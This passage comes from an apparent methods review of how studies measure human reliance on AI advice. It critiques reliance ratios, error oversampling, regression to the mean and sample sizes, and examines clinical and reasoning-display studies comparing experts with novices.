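Combining the two ratios can make the problem worse. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) defines an "Appropriate Reliance Ratio", which divides RAIR by 1 − RSR. Both groups in the worked example score 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. A person who never gives up a right answer for a wrong one has no score, because the denominator is zero. When the denominator is close to zero, small changes in RSR have large effects on the ratio. With a RAIR of 0.5, raising RSR from 0.95 to 0.98 raises the ratio from 10 to 25.

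### Averaging people or pooling cases

Pooling all of a group's cases almost always gives a defined ratio, but it moves that ratio towards the behaviour of the least accurate people, which can raise or lower it. Casolin and colleagues object that less accurate participants push the pooled RAIR up, but in their two-person example it rises only because the participant who follows advice makes the extra error. If the participant who ignores advice had made it, the pooled RAIR would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.33.

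Suppose half of the experts are 95% accurate with a RAIR of 0.3, and the other half are 85% accurate with a RAIR of 0.7. The less accurate half make three times as many errors, so the pooled RAIR is 0.6, while the average over people is 0.5. The average describes a typical expert, but an organisation counting errors would want to know the pooled figure, which is the share of the experts' correctable errors that they correct.

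Averaging across people is less precise because a person with one qualifying case counts as much as a person with ten. Pooling the cases can make the estimate look more precise than it is, unless the standard error accounts for similarities between answers from the same person.

### Oversampled AI errors

The cases needed to measure RSR become rarer as the AI improves. The next table shows how many questions each person would have to answer to produce five such cases on average, if errors are independent.

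| AI accuracy | RSR: novices | RSR: experts | RAIR: novices | RAIR: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 42 | 28 | 16 | 63 |
| 95% | 167 | 111 | 13 | 53 |
| 99% | 833 | 556 | 13 | 51 |

Few participants will answer hundreds of questions, so researchers often show them a higher share of errors than the AI would normally make. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, asked 46 lay people to diagnose a common cold, influenza or dengue fever from symptoms, with advice from two models. The models were right on 81.9% and 73.2% of test cases. Participants saw 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each model, which made the models look equally accurate and provided enough cases to calculate the reliance ratios.

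Oversampling the AI's errors changes when people should follow its advice. In the worked example, the AI is right in 73% of its disagreements with novices. If the researcher selects questions so that the AI is right on only half of them, that figure falls to 40%, and the figure for experts falls from 31% to 10%. A novice with no other information should therefore follow the AI in normal use but not in the experiment. Participants who notice the errors may learn to distrust the AI, and their RAIR would then underestimate how often people accept correct advice in practice.

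The kind of errors a model makes matters as well as how many it makes. Von Felten and colleagues trained one model mostly on dengue cases, so it diagnosed dengue too often. Average RAIR was 0.12 with this biased model and 0.55 with the balanced one, while average RSR was 0.75 with the biased model and 0.58 with the balanced one. Both models were right on exactly half of the cases shown, so the number of errors can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that some participants noticed the bias and stopped relying on the model. Participants had also read that dengue was very rare in Europe, which may have made even correct dengue diagnoses seem implausible. But the cases were sampled separately for each model, so differences in difficulty may have contributed.

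An AI's early errors may have a particularly strong effect on trust. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes an experiment in which the AI's first two recommendations were always the best available, because previous work had found that early mistakes could make people distrust an AI. The researchers adjusted the later recommendations to keep the AI's overall accuracy at 70%.

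After an experiment that oversamples AI errors, a researcher can put the measured RAIR and RSR into the gain formula along with the AI's real accuracy. The result is reliable only if people would respond in the same way to an AI that made fewer errors. Running the experiment at the real error rate avoids that assumption but requires many more participants.

### Splitting people on the answers under study

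Researchers without a separate measure of expertise sometimes divide participants by their scores in the experiment itself. This creates regression to the mean, because an unusually high or low score is partly luck and the luck doesn't carry over to new questions.

Suppose everyone's true accuracy is 75%. On a 20-question test, chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 10 points. If a researcher splits the participants at the median, the lower half average about 67% and the upper half about 83%. On 20 new questions, both halves average 75%. If the participants used a useless AI on the new questions, it would seem to have raised the accuracy of the "novices" by 8 points and lowered that of the "experts" by 8.

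The split also misleads in a two-stage trial, where people answer the same questions before and after seeing the advice. People whose first answers were lucky have fewer errors to correct. With the worked example's response rates, the lower half would gain 9.7 points from the advice and the upper half 2.8, although everyone has the same ability. On new questions, both halves would gain about 6 points.

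Casolin and colleagues measured ability and gain on the same 12 photographs, which weakens their comparison of more and less accurate participants. The less accurate participants improved in all four conditions, while the more accurate ones improved only in the condition without explanations, and the evidence for that improvement was weak.

If this split were due only to luck, with all participants in a condition equally able and all photographs equally difficult, the standard deviation of first-answer accuracy would be about 14 points. The actual standard deviation was 19 points without explanations, 21 with highlights, 18.5 with similar images and 13.5 with both. Luck could therefore account for about half of the variance in the first three conditions and all of it in the fourth, or less if the photographs differed in difficulty.

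In their tutorial experiment, He and colleagues compared scores before and after the tutorial only among the people who received it. The other half of the participants answered four ordinary questions instead and then completed the same second batch, so comparing the two groups would help to measure regression to the mean. If people in the group without the tutorial who had underestimated their scores also became much less accurate, the tutorial could not have caused the whole fall.

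He and colleagues also compared the most and least accurate quarters of their participants. RAIR was 0.64 in the top quarter and 0.21 in the bottom quarter, and RSR was 0.76 and 0.18. They attribute the low scores to under-reliance, but they grouped participants by the accuracy of their final answers in the same batch used to calculate RAIR and RSR. Anyone who gets all six final answers right must score 1 on both measures, where these are defined, and anyone who gets none right must score 0. Much of the gap could therefore come from how they formed the groups.

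Splitting participants by over-reliance causes a similar problem. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* divided participants into two equal groups by how often they gave the same answer as the AI when it was wrong or suboptimal. The high group had, by definition, given more of these poor answers, so comparing the groups' accuracy on the same questions would be partly circular.

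### What a pretest costs

A pretest on different questions prevents luck in the classification from affecting the measured gain. It also measures unaided accuracy better, because advice on early trials can influence first answers on later ones. Von Felten and colleagues found that participants who used the biased model chose dengue more often as the experiment went on, even in the answers they gave before seeing the advice for each case.

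The pretest takes time, however, and a short one puts some people in the wrong group. Suppose a sample is half novices, with a true accuracy of 60%, and half experts, with a true accuracy of 90%, and a researcher classifies anyone who answers at least five of six questions correctly as an expert. About 23% of the novices will be classified as experts and 11% of the experts as novices. If the explanation's true effect differs by 10 points between experts and novices, the difference between the classified groups will be only 6.6 points. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, the difference will be about 9.1 points.

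### Expertise is not randomised

Researchers can randomly assign explanations but not years of experience. Random assignment within each group supports causal claims about the explanation's effect on experts and on novices. The difference between those effects could still come from something other than experience that distinguishes the groups.

Chen and colleagues compared tutors with Prolific participants using t-tests, which don't adjust for age or other differences. Recruitment can also confound comparisons between groups split by measured accuracy. Casolin and colleagues recruited 95 people through the online work platform Mechanical Turk, 46 in person at a university and 133 through a programme for psychology students. The online workers received cash and a bonus for each correct final answer, while the others received a coffee voucher or course credit. If accuracy differed between these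 sources, comparing ability groups would also mean comparing people with different incentives.

Another possible confounder is how accurately people judge their own ability. Caplin, Li and colleagues found that workers with well-calibrated beliefs about their ability made better use of AI assistance. If experts are better calibrated than novices, they may use advice better for that reason rather than because they know more about the subject.

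Researchers can measure such differences and adjust for them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) included medical experience, legal experience, experience with constructed languages and English proficiency as separate variables in one model. But adjustment only accounts for differences that researchers measure. It can also remove too much. If expertise makes people more confident and confidence changes how they use explanations, adjusting for confidence removes part of the effect of expertise. An experimenter could instead train a random half of the novices, although a short course would not give them a professional's experience.

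### The sample size that moderation requires

Detecting moderation takes far more people than detecting an overall effect of the same size. Suppose $N$ people take part, half of them experts, and half of each group see an explanation. If scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ within each cell, the standard errors are

$$\text{SE}_{\text{overall}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad\qquad \text{SE}_{M} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

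When experts and novices each make up half of the sample, the standard error of each group's effect is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of the overall effect. Subtracting one group's effect from the other's multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{2}$ again, so estimating the moderation effect $M$ as precisely as the overall effect requires four times as many people. If $M$ is half as large as the overall effect, the same statistical power requires 16 times as many. If experts make up only 10% of the sample, the standard error of $M$ is 3.3 times that of the overall effect, instead of twice.

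He and colleagues chose their sample size by assuming a medium effect, the default in their software, and ended up with 249 participants. After the tutorial, they tested the effect of explanations separately among 37 people who had underestimated their scores and 50 who had overestimated them. The change in RSR was higher with explanations than without, by 0.17 among the underestimators and 0.25 among the overestimators.

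The difference between these effects is 0.08, with a 95% interval of about −0.42 to +0.58 if explanations were evenly divided within each group. The study therefore could not rule out large moderation in either direction.

Showing each participant both conditions removes much of the noise from differences between people. Von Felten and colleagues showed participants both of their models in random order. But what participants learn in one condition can affect how they behave in the next.

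### Models with person and item effects

A logistic mixed model can handle several of these problems together. For the cases that qualify for RAIR, if $P_{ij}$ is the probability that person $i$ ends up right on question $j$, the model is

$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + \beta_2 g_i + \beta_{12}x_i g_i + u_i + v_j$$

As before, $x$ indicates whether the person saw the explanation, $g$ indicates expertise and $\beta_{12}$ measures moderation, in log-odds. The new terms are $u_i$, the person's general tendency to accept right advice, and $v_j$, everyone's tendency to accept it on that question. In the example with easy and hard questions, $v_j$ would be higher for the easy ones, so the model would attribute the gap in RAIR to the questions instead of to expertise.

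The model also gives less weight to a person with one qualifying case than to one with ten. A person with no qualifying case contributes nothing, so the researcher doesn't have to invent a score for them.

A study needs enough people to estimate how much they vary. *Emergency Department Revisit Quality Review Screening* (2026) used a logistic mixed model with effects for raters and cases. Three people judged whether pairs of emergency visits warranted further assessment, and they answered yes for 21%, 11% and 7% of the pairs. Adjusting for the rater is sensible here, but three raters provide very little information about how much other raters would differ.

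Like other logistic regressions, these models can fail when everyone in a small group gives the same response. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) lists several fallbacks, including a penalised regression that keeps estimates from becoming extreme and simpler models that adjust the standard errors for repeated answers from the same person. These fallbacks are useful, but using them may mean that results within one paper rest on different statistical assumptions.

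Experts and novices who miss the same question aren't equivalent, even with a good model. An expert may have misread an easy question and recognise the mistake as soon as the AI disagrees, while a novice may have a firm misconception. Recording confidence in the first answer would help distinguish these cases.

### Separate abilities alone and with AI

Another approach is to estimate how good people are at working with AI separately from how good they are alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, do this with item response theory, a method that educational testers use to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. A minimal version has one equation for answers without AI and one for answers with it:

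$$\ln\frac{P^{\text{alone}}_{ij}}{1-P^{\text{alone}}_{ij}} = \theta_i - b_j \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{P^{\text{with AI}}_{ij}}{1-P^{\text{with AI}}_{ij}} = \kappa_i - b_j$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the person's ability without AI, $\kappa_i$ is their ability with AI and $b_j$ is the difficulty of the question. Because the model estimates difficulty, researchers can use it to compare people who answered different questions. A Bayesian version, like the one Riedl and Weidmann use, can also pull extreme estimates based on few answers towards the average, which reduces regression to the mean.

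Riedl and Weidmann applied their model to 667 people solving reasoning problems. Working with GPT-4o raised accuracy by 29 percentage points, and working with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23. These gains, which they call synergy, are relative to people working alone, so don't establish complementarity. The most able people still performed best with AI, while the least able gained most, as we would expect even if everyone used the AI equally well.

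*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports a statistical comparison of how well the models predict answers, which favoured two separate abilities by 50.9 points (standard error 10.2). People who benefited more from AI on problems it could solve alone also tended to benefit more on problems it couldn't (correlation 0.80). The paper argues that this would not happen if people were simply handing problems to the AI.

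Riedl and Weidmann also found that people who were better at inferring what others know and think did better when working with AI, but not when working alone. An expert at a task may therefore not be especially good at using AI for it, and researchers who classify people only by their unaided accuracy will miss this difference.

However, $\kappa$ describes overall performance with AI, so it combines accepting right advice with rejecting wrong advice. To test whether an explanation helps experts more than novices, a researcher would have to estimate $\kappa$ with and without the explanation, and would still need RAIR and RSR to learn which behaviour had changed.

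Estimating separate abilities also takes a lot of data. *ChatBench*, a public dataset of answers from people alone, AI alone and people using AI, contains 144,000 answers to 396 questions. Casolin and colleagues' experiment, with 274 participants and 12 photographs, produced 6,576 first and final answers.

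## What clinical studies find across levels of experience

Clinical studies often give specialists and trainees the same task, so they can compare experts with novices, a comparison that studies of crowd workers cannot make. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of health professionals using AI decision support. The studies were published between June 2013 and May 2025, and each had at least 30 participants. Most used deep-learning systems or advice that the researchers had made up, and only three used large language models.

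The studies examined expertise more often than any other factor (34 of the 45), and usually defined it by years of experience or level of training.

| Outcome | Studies | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in performance with AI | 17 | 9 similar, 6 larger for non-experts, 2 larger for experts |
| Following the AI's advice | 10 | 5 found that experts followed it less, 5 found no clear relationship |
| Trust and other attitudes | 5 | 4 found that experts trusted it less or found it less helpful, 1 found no relationship |

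(In their discussion, Jackson and colleagues give 16 as the number of performance studies, but their counts add up to 17.)

One explanation for the mixed results is the clinician's skill relative to the AI's. Experience mainly makes clinicians less willing to accept advice, and whether that makes their decisions worse depends on how good they are without it. If so, each group as a whole trusts the AI about as much as it should, because the clinicians with the least to gain from it also trust it least.

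The findings on following advice are harder to interpret than they look in the table, because the studies measured it in different ways. Eight studies in the full review used agreement with the AI and seven used switching. As in the worked example, more accurate people can switch less often without treating advice any differently. Their accuracy should also make them agree more often with a mostly accurate AI, so lower agreement among experts would be better evidence than less switching that they treat advice differently.

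### Why counting significant results cannot settle the matter

A study that finds no significant difference between experts and non-experts hasn't shown that their gains are equal, so nine "similar" results and eight differences don't establish that expertise matters about half the time. Suppose the AI helped non-experts more in all 17 studies, and each study had a 35% chance of detecting that difference. About six would report a larger gain for non-experts and the other 11 would report no difference, which is close to the actual counts.

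The studies may plausibly have had little chance of detecting a difference between experts and novices. The median study in the review had 86 participants. If half were experts and individual gains had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average gains of the two groups would have to differ by about 6 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting results also gives a study of 30 people the same weight as a study of several hundred, and it ignores the size of each effect. The six-to-two split among the significant results is weak evidence of a general direction, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time if each direction were equally likely.

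The "similar" category also combines studies in which experts and non-experts gained about equally with studies in which neither group gained. Jackson and colleagues say elsewhere in the review that AI didn't improve performance in two of the included studies, a trial of a chatbot for diagnosis and a study of chest X-rays. Those results are a poor guide to how the two groups' gains would compare with an AI that helped. Even a perfect count wouldn't show whether experts use advice differently, because unequal unaided accuracy can create or hide a difference in gains, as the worked example showed.

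Pooling effect sizes avoids some of these problems if the pooled number measures improvement from using AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026) reports a regression across studies in which seniority had no significant effect before adjustment (p = 0.165). After adjustment for the type of scan, junior clinicians did significantly worse with AI than senior ones (p = 0.005). The outcome was the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive reading when there is a fracture divided by the odds when there isn't. The juniors' ratio was about one eleventh of the seniors'. Because this compares only their performance with AI, juniors could have improved more than seniors and still done worse. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026) compares performance with and without AI and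 reports no significant improvement for junior or senior radiologists.

### Radiologists and the problem of lucky cases

Before 2024, several studies had linked the benefit of AI to a radiologist's experience. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested that link on a larger scale, with 140 radiologists and 324 patients. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, so the results describe an older kind of system. For each chest X-ray, radiologists gave the probability of each of 15 findings, such as a fracture or fluid around the lungs. With AI assistance, they saw the AI's probabilities but no explanation.

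Yu and colleagues took the average judgement of five chest specialists as the truth and measured each radiologist's error as the distance from it on a scale of 0 to 100. Radiologists' average errors without AI, the measure of unaided skill, ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. The benefit of AI, measured as the reduction in average error, ranged from −1.3 to +1.4 points, so the AI seemed to help some radiologists and harm others.

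Yu and colleagues found that radiologists' experience did not predict who would benefit from AI assistance. They compared radiologists with up to six years of experience, the median, to those with more, chest specialists to other radiologists, and those who had used AI tools to those who hadn't. None of these characteristics made a significant difference across all findings combined. When they used all three to predict each radiologist's benefit, those predicted to gain less gained 0.09 points, and those predicted to gain more gained 0.07.

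This null result is more informative than most. If the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between them would extend about half a point either way, which is small compared with unaided errors of 6 to 14 points. Experience might still matter with an AI that helped radiologists more on average.

Yu and colleagues then asked whether unaided error itself predicted the benefit. Here they had to deal with regression to the mean, since a radiologist who was unlucky on the unaided cases would seem to improve with AI whatever it did. Let $u$ be a radiologist's true average error without AI, $a$ their true average error with it, and $e$ the chance error in measuring $u$. A simple regression of measured benefit on measured unaided error gives a slope of

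$$\frac{\text{Cov}(u-a,\;u)+\text{Var}(e)}{\text{Var}(u)+\text{Var}(e)}$$

If the benefit is unrelated to skill, the covariance is zero, but the slope is still positive because the numerator includes $\text{Var}(e)$. That term is there because the same chance error enters both the unaided score and the benefit calculated from it.

Their solution, split sampling, uses different cases for the two quantities. For each case, they measured the benefit on that case and calculated the radiologist's unaided error from all the others. The $\text{Var}(e)$ in the denominator, which pulls the slope towards zero, needed a separate correction.

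When all the cases were used to measure both unaided error and benefit, each extra point of unaided error seemed to bring 0.36 points more benefit (p < 0.001). With split sampling, the slope was still positive but no longer significant. Among the 15 findings taken separately, three had a significant slope, but none survived a correction for the number of tests.

We would expect a small positive slope if everyone used the AI in the same way, and Martin's later analysis of radiologists was consistent with this. So Yu and colleagues' study shows no effect of expertise that needs a psychological explanation. Their results do show that a simpler analysis could easily have produced an apparent effect.

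*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a companion paper (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023; last revised November 2025), helps explain why the average benefit was so small. The 227 radiologists in the study did not improve on average with AI assistance, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. They did move towards its predictions, but their assessments improved when the AI was highly confident and got worse when it was uncertain, and these effects largely cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray.

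### Dermatologists who start level

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) directly. In their study, 223 dermatologists with up to 50 years of experience classified 24 skin lesions in two stages. They first moved a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant", then saw the AI's rating on a second slider and could move their own again. They saw no explanation, but they knew the AI was about 80% accurate. It was wrong on five of the 24 lesions.

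| | Up to 5 years | More than 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 62 | 161 |
| Unaided accuracy | 63.5% | 64.1% |
| Accuracy with AI | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Gain, in points | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The two groups were almost equally accurate without AI, so unaided accuracy can't have created or hidden much of a difference between their gains. The more experienced group gained 0.4 points more, which is well within what chance could produce. The spread of individual gains suggests a 95% interval for this difference of about −0.9 to +1.7 points, which is narrow in absolute terms but wide compared with the average gain from AI of only about 1 point.

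The gains were small because dermatologists rarely changed their answers. RAIR was 10.0% (139 of 1,384 cases) and RSR was 85.6% (487 of 569). At these rates, if errors are independent, a 10-point difference in unaided accuracy would change the gain by only about 1 point. A study of people who seldom act on advice is therefore likely to find similar gains for experts and novices.

The two ratios also raise doubt about the paper's main finding. Küper and colleagues conclude from how far participants moved the slider that they relied more on right advice than on wrong advice. But by the counts, participants corrected a wrong answer in 10.0% of cases when the AI was right, and lost a right answer in 14.4% when it was wrong. The scoring rule may account for some of this, because it treated the middle of the scale as wrong for every lesion. Moving the slider into the middle was enough to make a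 right answer wrong, but an answer on the wrong side became right only if the slider moved all the way across the middle.

Experience had a small effect on reliance. More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less, and this lower trust reduced RAIR by about 0.1 percentage points per year of experience and raised RSR by about the same amount. Over 20 years, that is roughly 2 points on each, which is noticeable for a RAIR of 10% but too little to change accuracy much. Unaided accuracy alone can't explain the effect, because it was so similar across the groups. Age could explain it, since more experienced doctors are also older, and older doctors may trust AI less for reasons other than experience.

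Doctors with more than five years of practice were about as good at the task as those with fewer, which suggests that years of experience are a poor measure of expertise for it. The study compares doctors by seniority, so it can't show how a more skilled dermatologist would respond.

### Technology dominance in the otitis study

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, used three measures from Cabitza and colleagues' 2023 work on technology dominance, the source of the eight-row dominance view. Technological impact compares errors without and with AI, and a value above 1 means fewer errors with it. Automation bias concerns cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong. Detrimental algorithmic aversion concerns cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right. The paper's counts show how the last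 two work:

$$\text{automation bias} = \frac{\text{right answers lost}}{\text{right answers kept}} = \frac{1-\text{RSR}}{\text{RSR}}$$

$$\text{algorithmic aversion} = \frac{\text{wrong answers kept}}{\text{wrong answers corrected}} = \frac{1-\text{RAIR}}{\text{RAIR}}$$

They are therefore RSR and RAIR expressed as odds, and higher values are worse. Technological impact also appears to be a ratio of odds, since the paper's value of 1.4 is closer to the ratio of the odds of error calculated from its counts (1.36) than to the ratio of the probabilities (1.23).

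In the worked example, both groups have an automation bias of 0.33 and an algorithmic aversion of 1. Only technological impact differs, at 1.8 for novices and 0.95 for experts, because it depends on how many answers each group already knew.

Hedman and colleagues asked 259 Swedish medical students and doctors to diagnose 21 photographs of eardrums as normal, acutely infected or containing fluid. Participants diagnosed all 21 alone, then saw them again in a new order with a probability for each diagnosis, presented as an AI's output but without an explanation. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities so that they favoured the right diagnosis for 18 images and a wrong one for three, an accuracy of 86%.

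| | Students | Up to 5 years | 6–10 years | 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 78 | 74 | 34 |
| Unaided accuracy | 64% | 61% | 64% | 69% |
| Accuracy with AI | 74% | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| Technological impact | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Automation bias | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| RSR implied by it | 42% | 45% | 48% | 53% |
| Algorithmic aversion | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
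| RAIR implied by it | 48% | 50% | 57% | 60% |

Both ratios improve with experience, which suggests that more experienced doctors judge advice better as well as being less willing to follow it. The gains also suggest better judgement. The most experienced doctors gained only 1 point less than the least experienced ones (11 against 12), whereas they would have gained about 4 points less if everyone had the study's overall RAIR and RSR. Differences in unaided accuracy may therefore be hiding an advantage for experience.

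Hedman and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the most experienced doctors were not misled by wrong suggestions. These doctors had an automation bias of 0.9, below the paper's threshold of 1 for being misled, but a group reaches 1 only when it loses as many right answers as it keeps. At 0.9, the doctors still lost 47% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. On the three images with wrong advice, their accuracy fell from 56% to 36%, a drop of 20 points and the largest of any group. The students' accuracy fell by fewer points, from 35% to 17%, but this was a proportional drop of about half, compared with just over a third for the most experienced doctors.

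The order of the tests makes all of these figures uncertain. Because participants answered every question before seeing any advice, their second answers could differ from their first for reasons unrelated to the AI. When the first answer was right and the AI supported it, participants still gave a wrong answer the second time in 284 of 3,132 cases, or 9%. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study, who revised each answer immediately, did so in 6 of 2,853 such cases, or 0.2%.

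This inconsistency could produce much of the apparent effect of experience. Someone who guesses right the first time may well guess differently the second time, while someone who knows the answer will tend to repeat it. The students scored 35% on the three misleading images, about what people would get by guessing among three diagnoses, so their low RSR might reflect lucky first guesses more than a tendency to follow bad advice. Testing a group twice without AI would have shown how many answers change anyway.

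Hedman and colleagues report 75% accuracy with AI, but the counts for the eight outcomes give 70%. The gap comes from the images where the AI was right, so it casts more doubt on the algorithmic aversion figures than on the automation bias figures.

### Explanations and the autism study

The radiologists, the dermatologists and the participants in the otitis study saw ratings or probabilities, so those comparisons concern advice rather than explanations. Jackson and colleagues found 13 clinical studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and declined in two. The evidence that the effect depends on experience comes from individual studies. In one, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain. In another, experts who found the explanations useful performed worse.

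In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed clinicians the basis for the AI's suggestion. Their system underlined sentences in a child's records that matched diagnostic criteria for autism, then suggested a diagnosis based on the number of matches. Eleven clinicians who had completed their medical training and ten trainees each judged four real cases in one-stage trials, two with the system and two without. Because the study compared the whole system with no AI, it can't isolate the effect of the underlining.

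| Right decisions | Trainees | Trained clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13 of 20 (65%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| With AI | 11 of 20 (55%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| With AI, right suggestion | 11 of 16 (69%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| With AI, wrong suggestion | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 (67%) |

The groups started with almost equal accuracy. With AI, accuracy was 10 points lower for trainees and 9 points lower for trained clinicians, but neither difference was distinguishable from chance. The reported effect of expertise is in the last two rows, where trainees did well only when the suggestion was right, and trained clinicians did slightly better when it was wrong (p = 0.031 for the interaction). Leroy and colleagues take this to mean that expertise protects people from bad advice but also makes them rely too much on their own diagnostic habits.

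Ten decisions with wrong advice are too few to support that conclusion. If one of the four trainee decisions had been right, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.15. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives p = 0.076 for 0 of 4 correct versus 4 of 6. The other half of the claim, that experts neglect good advice, rests on a difference of two decisions in 16. The analysis also treats every decision as independent, although each clinician made two with the system.

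The two groups' overall unaided accuracy is too similar to explain the pattern, but their accuracy on particular cases might. The system was wrong on only two children, whom the researchers called River and Obany. Without the system, trainees were right about River in three of four attempts and trained clinicians in neither of two. The one-stage trials can't show whether this explains the pattern, because participants gave no answer before seeing the system's suggestion. Clinicians could also adjust how strictly the system matched sentences to criteria, which could change its suggestion, so some may not have acted on its initial, wrong diagnosis.

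The researchers had also mistakenly left a sentence in River's records stating that the child had autism, while the system suggested the opposite. A clinician who rejected the suggestion might have used clinical judgement or simply read that sentence. Without River's case, the only evidence on wrong advice is that two trainees misjudged Obany's case and two trained clinicians judged it correctly.

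## How studies of displayed model reasoning measure its benefit

Most of the clinical studies showed doctors a rating or a probability, which gives them little to check. Language models can also display their reasoning as written steps. Readers might use the steps to catch mistakes, or they might follow the AI more because the steps sound convincing. The tutoring study suggests the second effect, because written reasoning raised over-reliance and lowered under-reliance without significantly changing accuracy.

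Five other recent studies showed people written reasoning or short written explanations, but they recorded different things.

| Task | People | First answers? | Control with advice alone? | Main outcomes | What the published figures give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 752 | yes | yes | agreement, accuracy | neither RAIR nor RSR |
| Used-car prices | 240 | no | yes | accuracy, following right and wrong advice | discrimination in final answers |
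| Reasoning problems | 50 | no | partly (a direct answer) | errors found, false alarms, preference | telling sound reasoning from flawed |
| Moral judgements | 800 | no | no | errors found, agreement, trust | telling sound reasoning from flawed |
| Trivia | 23, in nine teams | yes | no | accuracy, over- and under-reliance | a rough RSR for all teams together |

Only the hiring experiment has both features needed to measure how reasoning changes relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR).

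### Giving people knowledge the AI lacks

The hiring experiment in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) put the same people first at a disadvantage to the AI and then at an advantage. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions, then predicted whether each new candidate should be hired. For the first 20 candidates, they and the AI saw the same two scores, for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which they knew the AI didn't have. This score carried the most weight in the formula that determined the right answers. The researchers chose the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the extra score and less accurate than people with it.

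Because the same people serve as both novices and experts, the two groups can't differ in age, confidence or incentives, as they can when professionals are compared with lay people. But extra knowledge is a narrow kind of expertise. A real expert may have the same information as the model and interpret it better, and may not know what the model has missed. The rounds with extra knowledge also always came second, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

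Participants answered, saw the AI's recommendation, and answered again. The first group saw only the recommendation, after a pause with the message "AI is thinking". The second group also saw one paragraph of reasoning, and the third saw three paragraphs.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra knowledge | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
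| Rise in accuracy with extra knowledge | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Both groups that saw reasoning gained significantly less from the extra knowledge (p = 0.042 and 0.002). Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that seeing the reasoning led people to trust the AI too much and neglect what only they knew.

The 3.2-point shortfall in the last column may overstate the harm, because the paper reports that reasoning had already raised accuracy modestly in the first phase. Agreement in that phase was 2 points higher with extensive reasoning, so accuracy was at most 2 points higher, unless reasoning also made people reject more wrong advice. Second-phase accuracy was therefore probably 1.2 to 3.2 points lower with extensive reasoning than with none.

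On a yes/no task, we can use agreement and accuracy to work out whether the extra agreement was with right or wrong advice. Agreeing with right advice raises both, while agreeing with wrong advice raises agreement and lowers accuracy. When participants gained the extra knowledge, agreement fell by 2.5 points less with extensive reasoning than without it, and accuracy rose by 3.2 points less. These figures imply about 2.9 points more agreement with wrong advice and 0.4 points less with right advice.

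A general increase in willingness to follow the AI could produce much of this apparent loss of judgement. People who know more than the AI are usually right when they disagree with it, so most of the disagreements they give up are ones they should have kept. Extensive reasoning removed similar shares of the final disagreements in the two phases, 18% in the first and 19% in the second. Brief reasoning removed 12% and 18%, which fits this account less well. In the worked example, an explanation that made everyone more willing to switch raised novices' accuracy and lowered experts'. The hiring experiment may show the same effect within each person.

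RAIR and RSR would help settle this. The researchers collected the first answers needed to calculate them, but the paper reports only final agreement and accuracy.

The reasoning that participants read was also more polished than a model's raw output. Chen, Gao and Liang point out that raw reasoning contains self-checks and signs of uncertainty, which could warn a reader. But they instructed a model to give three reasons supporting the final decision in the extensive version, and clear and unambiguous reasoning in the brief version, which probably removed most of these warnings. The results therefore apply best to products that show a tidy summary of the reasoning, which is common practice.

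### Short explanations for used-car prices

The explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* were even shorter, at one or two sentences. Participants had experience buying or evaluating used cars, but the researchers excluded professional dealers and appraisers. In one-stage trials, each person judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right for 75% of the cars.

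| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Right final decisions | 62.4% | 65.4% |

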